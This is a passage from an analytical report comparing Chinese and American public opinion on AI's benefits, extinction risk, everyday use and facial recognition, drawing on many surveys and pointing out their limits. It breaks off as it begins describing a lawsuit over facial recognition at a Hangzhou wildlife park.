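The largest gap between optimism and fear appears among students at China's two most prestigious universities, in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024). Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited them on "Treehole", online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each (at most about $2.80). About 60 per cent of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li believe is close to the real ratio at the two universities.

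Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.49 per cent disagreed. Most (63.71 per cent) disagreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 17.32 per cent agreed and 18.97 per cent were neutral or uncertain. The students ranked "misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

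They were not indifferent to what AI might do. A worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems had the support of 35.16 per cent, with 43.29 per cent against. State regulation of AI had the support of 85.3 per cent, and 60.7 per cent rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. (The summary at the top of the published survey misprints these last two figures as 31 and 7 per cent.)

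When students ranked the risks posed by AI, surveillance or loss of privacy came top, with 26.64 per cent of first choices and the highest total score. Existential risk was second by first choices and third by total score, behind misinformation. The same students put AI last among the causes of extinction, a list that included nuclear war. Both results can hold because the other risks in the AI ranking included inequality, political tension and biased algorithms, and a student may rank extinction high among these because it would be the worst outcome, even if it is unlikely.

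The surveillance result is also relevant to whether the students hid their opinions. Many named surveillance as their chief concern, even though the Chinese state runs much of it and they had given their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies, and Corvino and Li caution that fear of the authorities could have affected the answers, especially on regulation and cooperation, where majorities agreed with official policy. Such fear seems less likely to have affected answers about human extinction, which is further from domestic politics than either of those topics.

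### Why 68 per cent and 17 per cent can both be right

Zeng and Sun asked whether *strong AI* poses an existential risk, while Corvino and Li asked whether *AI* could eventually threaten the human race. An engineer who believes that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but that nobody will ever build it, would say yes to the first question and could say no to the second.

There were probably many such people, because only half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. If everyone who saw a threat was in the half who expected superior AI, then about 35 per cent of that half saw one. If the same share of the other students would have seen a threat when asked to assume that such AI existed, the figure for the whole sample would rise from 17 to 35 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that the assumption built into the 2021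 question explains a large part of the difference, but far from all of it.

The word "worried" probably explains some of the rest. Corvino and Li's heading for the question is about how worried the students are that AI might one day endanger humanity, although they report the answers as agreement and disagreement. A person can accept that a risk exists without worrying about it, as most people do with asteroids. The students could also choose a neutral answer, and almost a fifth did.

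The samples also differed. Zeng and Sun's questionnaire spread through the contacts of researchers who study AI ethics. People who answer 13 questions about strong AI without payment probably find the subject important. The students had a small financial reason to take part, whatever they thought of AI.

The effect of the three years between the surveys is harder to judge. In 2021 most respondents thought strong AI was far off. The most common date they gave was 2050, and the next most common was after 2120. (Corvino and Li misread a cumulative figure, which includes all the earlier dates, when they report that around 90 per cent expected it only after 2120.) By 2024 the students could talk to chatbots every day, which might have made them more afraid of what would come next or less impressed by the idea of an all-powerful machine. Different people answered different questions in the two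 surveys, so the fall from 68 to 17 per cent cannot be read as a change in Chinese opinion.

### The same questions in the United States

Corvino and Li took several questions from American polls, so their results are easier to compare with American ones than most. Their main model was a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which questioned 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and weighted the answers to represent the population. Rethink Priorities had adapted questions from a YouGov poll held shortly before.

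| Subject | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten or end the human race | 17% agree | 46% concerned (YouGov) |
| Rank of AI among named causes of extinction | last | last |
| Pause in AI development | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% find it at least moderately likely |
| Worried about AI in daily life | 31% | 28% |
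| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |

The first row shows a gap of 29 percentage points, but its size depends heavily on which American question is used. YouGov also asked how *likely* AI was to cause human extinction, and 44 per cent said somewhat or very likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within a set period, only 22 per cent considered it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten. Comparing the Chinese students' 17 per cent with that 9 per cent could give the misleading impression that the students were more worried.

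Americans also ranked AI last among five named causes of human extinction. Only 4 per cent picked it as the most likely, compared with 8 per cent for a pandemic, the next lowest, and 42 per cent for nuclear war. The students' ranking is therefore not evidence that complacency about AI is specifically Chinese. The students were also no less worried about AI in their daily lives. About half worried little or not at all about its effects on them, compared with 72 per cent of Americans, although a fifth of the students chose a neutral answer that only the Chinese questionnaire offered.

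The difference is clearer on a pause. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders supported the idea and others opposed it, and still found twice as many supporters as opponents. In both Chinese surveys, about a third of respondents supported a pause. Opposition was higher among the students (43 per cent) than in April 2023 (31 per cent), but the students' survey did not offer the answer that a pause would not work, so some who thought this may have said they opposed a pause.

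All these comparisons are between students at two elite universities and American adults. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much that could matter. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. If elite students in China differ from their compatriots in the same way, Corvino and Li's results understate the concern of the wider Chinese public. But the students' age could make the results overstate it, since Rethink Priorities found that younger Americans were more likely than older ones to see some chance of extinction from AI. No Chinese survey has put these questions to a cross-section of students and non-students, so either effect could be larger in China.

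### American concern in 2025 and 2026

Americans have since expressed more worry. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the blog SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In 2023, YouGov's figure on a similar question was 44 per cent. In another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if developed without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns on this danger, and its question, like Zeng and Sun's, contains an assumption, here that the safeguards are missing.

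The subject dominated the news in September 2026. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused both of acting irresponsibly, and the heads of both companies called for slower development. Within days, the consultancy Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue.

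At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is 27 points higher than YouGov's similar figure from 2023, but part of the rise may come from Quinnipiac's softer wording (could "potentially threaten") and from that month's headlines.

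Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a much lower figure from an early summer poll, in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important political issues. The 27 per cent figure is low partly because respondents had to call extinction *likely*, which is a much stronger claim than seeing a moderate risk of it. Still, the American polls of 2025 and 2026 range from 27 to 73 per cent, so the difference from China can look small or enormous depending on which poll is used.

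The same is true of a pause. When Quinnipiac University offered Americans four answers about the pace of development, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly describes a public that wants to slow AI but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64 per cent chose "too fast" and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many Americans, then, prefer a slowdown to a full stop when offered both. The Chinese respondents of 2023 and 2024 had no such option, and some who rejected a pause might have accepted a slowdown.

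In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. The Tsinghua and Peking University students had a similar priority, with surveillance at the top of their list.

### What surveys of AI researchers add

Specialists' answers depend on the question as much as the public's do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half gave a probability of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who declined to take part because many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who already expect a catastrophe.

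For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. In mid-2024 they received 4,260 usable responses from researchers in 92 countries. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named the problem of keeping AI in line with human values or under control. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

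Neither result can be taken to represent Chinese researchers. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents who gave a country, about 8 per cent, or roughly 300 people, worked in China. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, attitude, and whether they worked in a university or a company, but not by country. They also surveyed only researchers who had published in English, and did so in English, which favours Chinese scientists with international contacts. Zeng and Sun's survey, which also included about 300 AI researchers and developers, remains the more direct evidence on AI professionals in China, but it is five years old.

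### How far the gap on benefits extends to extinction

Chinese data mostly lag behind American data. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, found that Chinese participants considered AI surpassing human intelligence one of the riskier prospects on a long list, as risky as AI supervising private life. But every Chinese participant who rated misuse by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score, which suggests that very few people rated each item.

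A survey that Ipsos carried out in early 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is a much better source for comparing countries than any pairing of the older polls, because it used the same question everywhere. A thousand internet users in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, said how far they agreed that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. The average in Germany was 5.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.49 for mass unemployment. Jungherr and colleagues wanted to explain attitudes to military AI, so their main analysis merges this item with three other risks. The averages for single countries are in the supplement. Because of the word "unchecked", respondents again had to assume the worst case, so agreement would not show that they expect it to happen.

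On the older evidence, Chinese and American respondents also differ on extinction, but this gap is less certain than the gap on benefits and probably smaller. The two most similar questions show a gap of 29 points, compared with 34 to 55 for general attitudes, but they compare Chinese students with American adults. Support for a pause differs by 16 to 26 points between the same students and respondents to the American polls of 2023. There is no sign that Chinese respondents want less regulation than Americans do.

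The two gaps are probably linked to some extent. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so a country with more such people should have more opponents. But the link can be loose. In the 2021 survey, a large majority of respondents wanted strong AI, and a large majority also considered it an existential risk. The rise in American concern has widened the gap considerably if Chinese views have not changed since 2024, but the gap may be no larger than before if Chinese concern has risen too.

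## Everyday applications and the experience of benefit

The most common explanation for Chinese optimism is that people in China encounter AI mainly as a useful service. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, told The New York Times that AI already helps with many things and that people like it because they find it useful. Dangers such as unemployment or greater inequality still feel remote. According to the Times article, which The Star republished, companies competing for users put AI into popular apps, the leading chatbots are free, and robots and driverless taxis make the technology visible in the street, so people judge AI by these experiences. Market data support most of these claims about deployment, but the evidence that deployment makes people optimistic comes largely from interviews and expert opinion.

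### AI in the apps people already had

Alibaba, ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan compete constantly for the same users, most recently with AI. An assistant in a mapping app suggests where to eat, and one in a shopping app helps users choose between two pairs of shoes. Medical chatbots help patients avoid long hospital queues. Such functions can reach most of the country almost at once. In the first half of 2026, the shopping app Taobao had 983 million monthly users, the payment app Alipay 952 million and the map app Amap 913 million, according to a ranking by the market research firm QuestMobile in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

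Only some of those people use the AI functions, and some may not realise that they are using AI. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about social media, voice assistants and facial recognition for the KPMG study, 36 per cent of respondents on average did not know that these technologies depend on AI. A good restaurant suggestion from a map app is unlikely to improve someone's opinion of AI if they don't know that the app uses it.

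Chatbots are easier to recognise as AI. ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million and DeepSeek with 130 million. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) reports that Doubao had reached 419 million by September. The average user opened it 72 times that month and used it for 132.5 minutes, or between four and five minutes a day. That is about 1 per cent of the 189.8 hours that the average Chinese mobile internet user spent online in September. AI office tools are growing faster, with 193 million monthly users in October, 84 per cent more than in July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

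The Star also points out that most leading Chinese models are free, while Americans must pay to use every feature of ChatGPT. But Americans can use basic chatbots for free, so price probably explains little of the difference in attitudes. In the KPMG study, 70 per cent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and only 18 per cent used tools they paid for themselves. Chinese companies have even given away money and luxury cars to attract downloads, so high download numbers are poor evidence of enthusiasm, and the figures on repeated use are better evidence.

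Driverless taxis and service robots in hotels and restaurants are the most visible applications, but the evidence that they affect opinion is anecdotal. A proper test would compare attitudes in similar cities with and without driverless taxis, ideally before and after the taxis arrived.

### How many people use AI in each country

The official China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) estimated that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by mid-2026. Of these users, 76 per cent asked it questions, 48 per cent used it for images or video, and about a third used it for work summaries, minutes or slides (郑, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*, 2026). CNNIC had counted 515 million users in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier (Newsgd, *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*). By December 2025 there were 602 million, or 42.8 per cent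 of the population (Xinhua, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*, 2026).

Many Americans use AI too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 65 per cent of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. The Pew Research Center's figure for chatbot use was lower, at 49 per cent in June 2026, but up from 33 per cent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

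The contrast looks much greater in the KPMG study. Asterisk magazine cites its often-repeated finding that 88 per cent of Chinese respondents intentionally use AI at work, compared with 48 per cent of Americans. These figures probably count only employees who use it at least every few months, because the shares who used it at all were higher, at 93 and 66 per cent.

| Measure of use | Date | China | US |
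|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools at least every few months (KPMG) | November 2024 to January 2025 | 89% | 53% |
| AI at work, probably at least every few months (KPMG) | same | 88% | 48% |
| AI at work, any use (KPMG) | same | 93% | 66% |
| Generative AI, share of whole population | mid-2026 | over 50% | – |
| Large language model in the past week, adults | May 2026 | – | 65% |
| Chatbots, adults | June 2026 | – | 49% |

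The Chinese figures are hard to reconcile. At the end of 2024, 89 per cent of KPMG's Chinese respondents said they used AI tools, but CNNIC put generative AI users at only about 18 per cent of the population. KPMG asked adults about AI tools of every kind, while CNNIC's figure covers only generative AI and includes children. KPMG's Chinese respondents were also unusually well educated. Seventy-six per cent had a university degree, whereas only 37.5 per cent of the generative AI users in CNNIC's mid-2025 data had a junior college qualification or higher.

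The KPMG study therefore probably exaggerates the difference in use between the two countries. The 2026 data suggest that roughly half of each population now uses generative AI, so differences in rates of use do little to explain the current gap in attitudes.

### Are users more favourable because they use it?

People who use AI more tend to trust it more. Among employees in the KPMG study, the correlation between how often they used AI at work and how far they trusted it there was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between trust and good experiences with AI at work was 0.53. These are substantial correlations for survey data, but frequency of use still accounts statistically for only about a fifth of the variation in trust. The 0.46 figure is also worldwide, so it may partly reflect differences between countries, since employees in countries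 such as China and India both use AI more and trust it more.

Trust could also lead people to use AI. Among employees who never used AI at work, 12 per cent gave a lack of trust as a reason, and in the United States and several other rich countries the share was 15 to 20 per cent. Far more, 58 per cent worldwide, said that AI was not helpful or necessary for their work. Income and training may also affect both use and trust. People with high incomes were twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes, and they used it much more.

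Gillespie and colleagues questioned each person only once and warn against drawing conclusions about causes. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could recruit Chinese people who do not use chatbots, give a random half of them free access and some instruction for several months, and then compare the two halves' opinions. Without such a study, the case that useful services have changed opinions in China depends mainly on judgements like Bai's.

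Even if use had a strong effect, it could not account for the whole gap between 69 and 35 per cent in the KPMG study. If no non-user in either country thought that benefits outweigh risks, about 78 per cent of Chinese users must have thought so. With the same share among American users, the American total would be 41 per cent, six points above the actual figure. A less extreme assumption is that regular use raises the share of favourable answers by 46 points, which treats the entire correlation as an effect of use. The difference in use would then explain about 17 of the 34 points.

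### Chinese optimism is older than the chatbots

Ipsos found that a large majority in China viewed AI favourably in 2022, before anyone there could use ChatGPT or a local equivalent, and again in 2024, before most of the growth that CNNIC recorded. Chatbots therefore can't have created Chinese optimism, although older applications, such as translation or route planning, could have contributed to it.

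The KPMG surveys in 2022 and 2024 included some of the same questions, so their results give a rough idea of how opinion changes as AI use spreads.

| Average score, or share of employees | China 2022 | China 2024 | US 2022 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 89% | 93% | 37% | 66% |
| Trust in AI at work (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Willingness to rely on AI in general (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
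| Benefits outweigh risks (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Worry about AI (higher means more worried) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Use of AI at work rose by 29 points in the United States, yet Americans became more worried and less convinced of the benefits. People in China became slightly less worried, but also rated the balance of benefits and risks a little lower.

The pattern is the same in the other countries covered by both surveys. Use at work increased in all 17, while the average score for benefits against risks fell in 15 and stayed the same in Estonia and South Korea. Countries with more users in 2024 had more favourable publics, with a correlation of about 0.86 calculated from the published national averages. But opinion changed by about the same amount in countries where AI spread quickly as in the rest, and the correlation between growth in use and change in opinion is only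 about 0.1. These figures can't rule out a modest effect of use, because they cover only 17 countries, the averages are rounded and the respondents were different each year. They do suggest that heavy use and favourable opinions occur together mostly for reasons that were already present in 2022.

### Why Americans use AI and still disapprove of it

Many Americans separate what AI does for them from what they think it will do to society. Most users in the Elon University poll were positive about their own experience, saying, for example, that chatbots had helped them learn new things or had given better advice than family or friends might have. But 69 per cent of American adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. When Rainie and Anderson offered two opposing statements about purpose in life, 64 per cent chose the statement that AI would undermine it by replacing people in most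 tasks. In the Pew survey that TechSpot describes, only 16 per cent thought AI would benefit society.

The KPMG averages fit this distinction. Between 2022 and 2024, American employees' trust in AI at work hardly changed, while Americans' willingness to rely on AI in general fell. People may learn from using a chatbot that it writes decent emails, but they cannot learn from this whether their children will find jobs.

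Some users' experiences are also unpleasant. Fifty-one per cent of American users said they had at least sometimes felt lazy or felt they were taking easy shortcuts, 39 per cent thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. Users are also more pessimistic than non-users on at least one question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of chatbot users expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 47 per cent of non-users. Education may explain this difference, since graduates were much more likely than other Americans to expect a wider gap.

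Age differences also complicate the idea that familiarity brings approval. Across the KPMG study's 47 countries, people under 35 used and trusted AI more than people over 55. In the United States, however, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

Americans also dislike the companies that make AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans regularly ask chatbots about health and household budgets but think AI companies and their leaders have too much influence on lawmakers. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) also reports growing use, including for health, and continuing scepticism about the companies. In the KPMG study, more than 90 per cent of people in China had at least moderate confidence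 in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. The American share was between 46 and 60 per cent.

This kind of confidence seems to matter more than expected benefits. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates how strongly each of several beliefs predicts trust in AI when the others are held constant. Confidence in institutions and existing safeguards had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. Like the correlations, these estimates cannot establish causes, since someone who already likes AI may trust Alibaba or Google more for that reason. But if they are roughly right, a useful product from a distrusted company will increase trust in AI only modestly.

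### Large benefits or distant dangers?

People in China expect more benefit from AI than Americans do, with an average score of 3.7 out of 5 in the KPMG study compared with 3.1. But respondents in 13 other countries, including Mexico, Brazil and India, expected more, and Italy, Portugal and Romania had the same score. If useful services were the main reason for Chinese optimism, China would probably rank higher.

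China stands out more for its respondents' low concern about the risks. Their average concern, 3.1 out of 5, was tied with Japan's as the lowest of the 47 countries. On whether benefits outweigh risks, China scored 5.1 out of 7, second only to Nigeria. Italy scored 4.1 and Portugal 3.9, although respondents there expected the same level of benefits as those in China. People in different countries may use such scales differently, but the pattern supports Bai's remark about remote dangers better than the claim that convenience has won people over.

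Many people in China do see dangers in AI. Gillespie and colleagues report that 67 per cent of KPMG's Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes, although only 10 per cent thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. Asterisk adds that 49 per cent expected AI to replace jobs. It also argues that people may use a technology because they cannot easily manage without it, as with mobile payment in shops that make it hard to pay in cash. A high rate of use therefore doesn't show whether people are pleased with a technology or have no choice but to use it.

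### Errors, sexual deepfakes and dependence on AI companions

Chinese users also encounter AI's faults in everyday use. Among KPMG's Chinese respondents who had experience with the kind of AI they were asked about, 89 per cent reported better efficiency and 62 per cent reported inaccurate results. Seventy-three per cent of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 78 per cent had relied on its output without checking it. Seventy per cent of Chinese respondents were unsure whether they could trust online content, because it might be AI-generated. Most of these people evidently thought the benefits outweighed the errors, which is easier to accept when the error is a wrong date in a presentation than a wrong diagnosis.

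Sexual deepfakes are different because they harm someone other than the tool's user. A woman who has never opened an image generator can find her face in a pornographic picture. Surveys of satisfied users will therefore largely miss the danger that the Chinese feminist group was complaining about when it publicised tutorials for making such images. So far, such concerns have not produced a visible difference between men's and women's general attitudes to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found none on any of their main measures across the 47 countries, though their questions did not focus on sexual images. Companies can limit this kind of abuse when they choose to. Soon after releasing Seedance 2.0, ByteDance said it would temporarily restrict videos of real people.

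Enjoying an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, can itself lead to harm. A lonely person who talks to one for hours may rate it very highly and still be worse off if it replaces human company. That person would appear as a success in usage figures and might well be classed as an optimist in a poll on benefits and risks. The Star reports that the Chinese government has ordered companies to prevent users from becoming dependent on these products.

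## Facial recognition: convenience, security and privacy

People in China were using facial recognition several years before they could use chatbots. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reported that by the end of 2019 the technology had spread to airports, hotels, online shopping and public toilets. It was probably the first AI that many people knowingly dealt with, since the software that picks videos on a phone is much harder to notice. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reports that a city in Henan province put facial recognition cameras beside a river to help prevent drownings, and that police in several cities used the technology to catch about 60 suspects at concerts by the Hong Kong pop star Jacky Cheung. From December 2019, anyone buying a SIM card had to have their face scanned.

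### Acceptance in China, Germany, Britain and the United States

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) provide the best comparison between China and the West in *Between security and convenience*. In August and September 2019 they surveyed 6,633 people in four countries through more than 100 apps and mobile websites that offered small rewards such as vouchers. People agreed to take part before they knew the subject, so few can have joined because they felt strongly about it. Quotas and weights made the samples resemble each country's internet users aged 18 to 65. The researchers excluded the 8 per cent who had never heard of facial recognition, leaving 6,099 people, including 1,628 in China.

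Respondents said whether they accepted or opposed facial recognition in general, on a five-step scale, and then answered more specific questions.

| Share of respondents | China | Britain | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept private use | 71% | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
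| Accept central government as provider | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| See more benefits than risks | 68% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

(The paper's discussion gives a few different figures, such as 30 per cent for private use in Britain. The table follows its results.)

Chinese respondents were 20 points less likely to accept government use of facial recognition than private use, which here means personal use such as unlocking one's own phone. If they had only been giving the answers they thought the state wanted, they should have accepted government use at least as often. Kostka and colleagues acknowledge that fear may still have raised the Chinese figures somewhat.

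Only 17 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted private companies as providers of facial recognition, a smaller share than in the United States. In the later KPMG study, more than 90 per cent of people in China had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. The contrast is surprising, but someone can have moderate confidence in Alibaba and still not want it to keep a database of faces.

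In China, 68 per cent of respondents saw more benefits than risks in facial recognition, and 69 per cent later said the same of AI as a whole in the KPMG study. The American shares were 51 per cent for facial recognition and 35 per cent for AI. This comparison is rough because the two surveys were five years apart and worded differently. Still, the gap between the countries was only half as large for facial recognition as for AI, which we would not expect if good experiences with face scans were the main source of Chinese optimism.

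### Which beliefs went with acceptance

Kostka and colleagues then estimated how strongly each belief or characteristic was related to acceptance when the others were held constant. They report odds ratios, where 2 means that people with a certain belief had twice the odds of giving a more accepting answer, and 1 means that the belief made no difference.

Respondents who expected better security were more accepting of facial recognition, with odds ratios of 3.0 in Germany, 2.3 in the United States and 2.0 in Britain. The paper gives 1.0 for China, but its text describes a large positive effect in all four countries, so the number is probably a mistake. Respondents who expected greater efficiency were also more accepting in every country, and those who expected convenience were more accepting everywhere except Germany. Chinese respondents who considered facial recognition more reliable than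 other ways of proving identity had 2.2 times the odds of accepting it. Respondents who expected privacy violations or more discrimination were less accepting in all four countries.

Chinese respondents who expected more surveillance were less accepting of facial recognition, which contradicts the idea that people in China don't mind being watched. In Britain and the United States this expectation made no significant difference, and in Germany, oddly, it was associated with more acceptance. In a second study of the four countries, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (2022), which covered official use of the technology, privacy concerns had the biggest influence on attitudes in every country.

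People in China who often used facial recognition privately were more accepting of it, but frequent exposure to it in public made no significant difference. This fits the view that convenience increases acceptance, though people who already like the technology will also use it more.

Some respondents may not have known what they were judging. A fifth of the Germans said they had seen facial recognition in streets or railway stations, although only one German station had tested it by then. The survey reached people through shopping and photo apps, which is a poor way to learn the views of those most exposed to the technology's harshest use. Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region.

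### Ordinary cameras, AI cameras and public shaming

A newer experiment separates attitudes to AI from attitudes to cameras. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed pictures and descriptions of three kinds of traffic surveillance to 601 people in China, Europe and the United States. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI detects accidents and violations and alerts officers. In the third, AI also identifies offenders by their faces and displays their photos, names and ID details on roadside screens. Chinese authorities have used such screens to shame jaywalkers.

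| Average acceptance (1 to 7) | China | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| Cameras with AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Cameras with AI and public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Acceptance of ordinary cameras was nearly the same everywhere. Adding AI to the cameras made no difference in China but lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the United States. If Chinese respondents had simply been more agreeable or more afraid of criticising the authorities, they should have rated ordinary cameras higher too.

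Chinese respondents rated AI cameras as only slightly more capable than ordinary ones (5.03 against 4.96) and only slightly riskier (4.27 against 4.21). Europeans' risk ratings rose from 4.12 for ordinary cameras to 4.88 for AI ones, and Americans' rose from 4.12 to 4.98. Chinese respondents therefore stood out for their low concern about the risk AI adds, much as they did in the KPMG study.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people in China may be more used to AI and that Western stories about rebellious machines may play a part, but they tested neither idea. They surveyed only about 200 people per region, recruited some of them through other participants, and did not record respondents' education.

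### Leaked faces and compulsory scans

In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, suggested that Chinese people did not care about privacy and would give it up for convenience. Many people responded angrily online, according to The World of Chinese. A survey of 8,000 people that year by the state broadcaster China Central Television and Tencent Research, part of the company that owns WeChat, also contradicted him. Soo reports in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* that 76.3 per cent saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, while about a third saw AI as a threat to their jobs. Respondents still believed that AI had great potential.

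In late 2019, a research centre affiliated with the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily surveyed 6,152 people online about facial recognition. According to the BBC's *Chinese residents worry about rise of facial recognition*, 80 per cent were concerned about operators' lax security, 74 per cent wanted the option of traditional identification, and 84 per cent wanted to be able to see their data and request its deletion. Fifty-seven per cent worried that someone could track their movements. Between 60 and 70 per cent also thought the technology made public places safer.

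The fear of leaks was realistic. Borak's *Nearly 80% of people in China worry about facial recognition data leaks* mentions 5,000 pictures of faces that a local news outlet found on sale online, together with bank account, ID and phone numbers. A criminal with all of these can try to impersonate the victim to a bank, and the victim cannot change their face as they would a password. The trade continued, and People's Daily's *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025) reports a price of half a yuan per face on illegal platforms. It also describes a home renovation company that secretly recorded customers' faces in its shops so that staff could tell which branches a customer had visited, how often, and how they had bargained.

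In October 2020 more than 20,000 people answered a survey by Southern Metropolis Daily and a task force on personal data in apps. Almost 65 per cent thought facial recognition was being abused, according to Global Times' *Many think facial recognition technologies are being abused* (2020). This view was more common in large cities, where the technology was more widespread, so more contact with it did not always bring more trust. More than 30 per cent of respondents reported losses or invasions of privacy because of leaked or misused face data. Yet 65.24 per cent said the benefits outweighed the negative effects. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30 per cent must have thought facial recognition was being abused but was still worth having.

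People were much less tolerant when asked about particular places. In a Beijing News survey of 1,515 people in January 2021, 87.46 per cent opposed facial recognition in commercial areas and 68.64 per cent opposed it at the entrances to residential areas. Borak reports in *Facial recognition is used in China for everything from refuse collection* that disapproval ranged from 43 to 52 per cent for places such as hospitals, schools and offices. The 67 per cent acceptance that Kostka and colleagues found was for the technology in general. Someone may happily unlock a phone with their face but resent a shop that scans it without asking. None of these Chinese surveys is known to have used a random sample of the population, so their exact percentages deserve little weight, but they all found that both approval and unease were common.

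### Guo Bing and the wildlife park

In April 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, and his wife bought annual passes to Hangzhou Safari Park in eastern China. The park photographed them and took their fingerprints, which they would use to enter. In October it replaced the fingerprint readers with facial recognition and sent Guo a text message asking him to register. When he went to the park, staff told him he could not enter without registering. Guo refused and sued.

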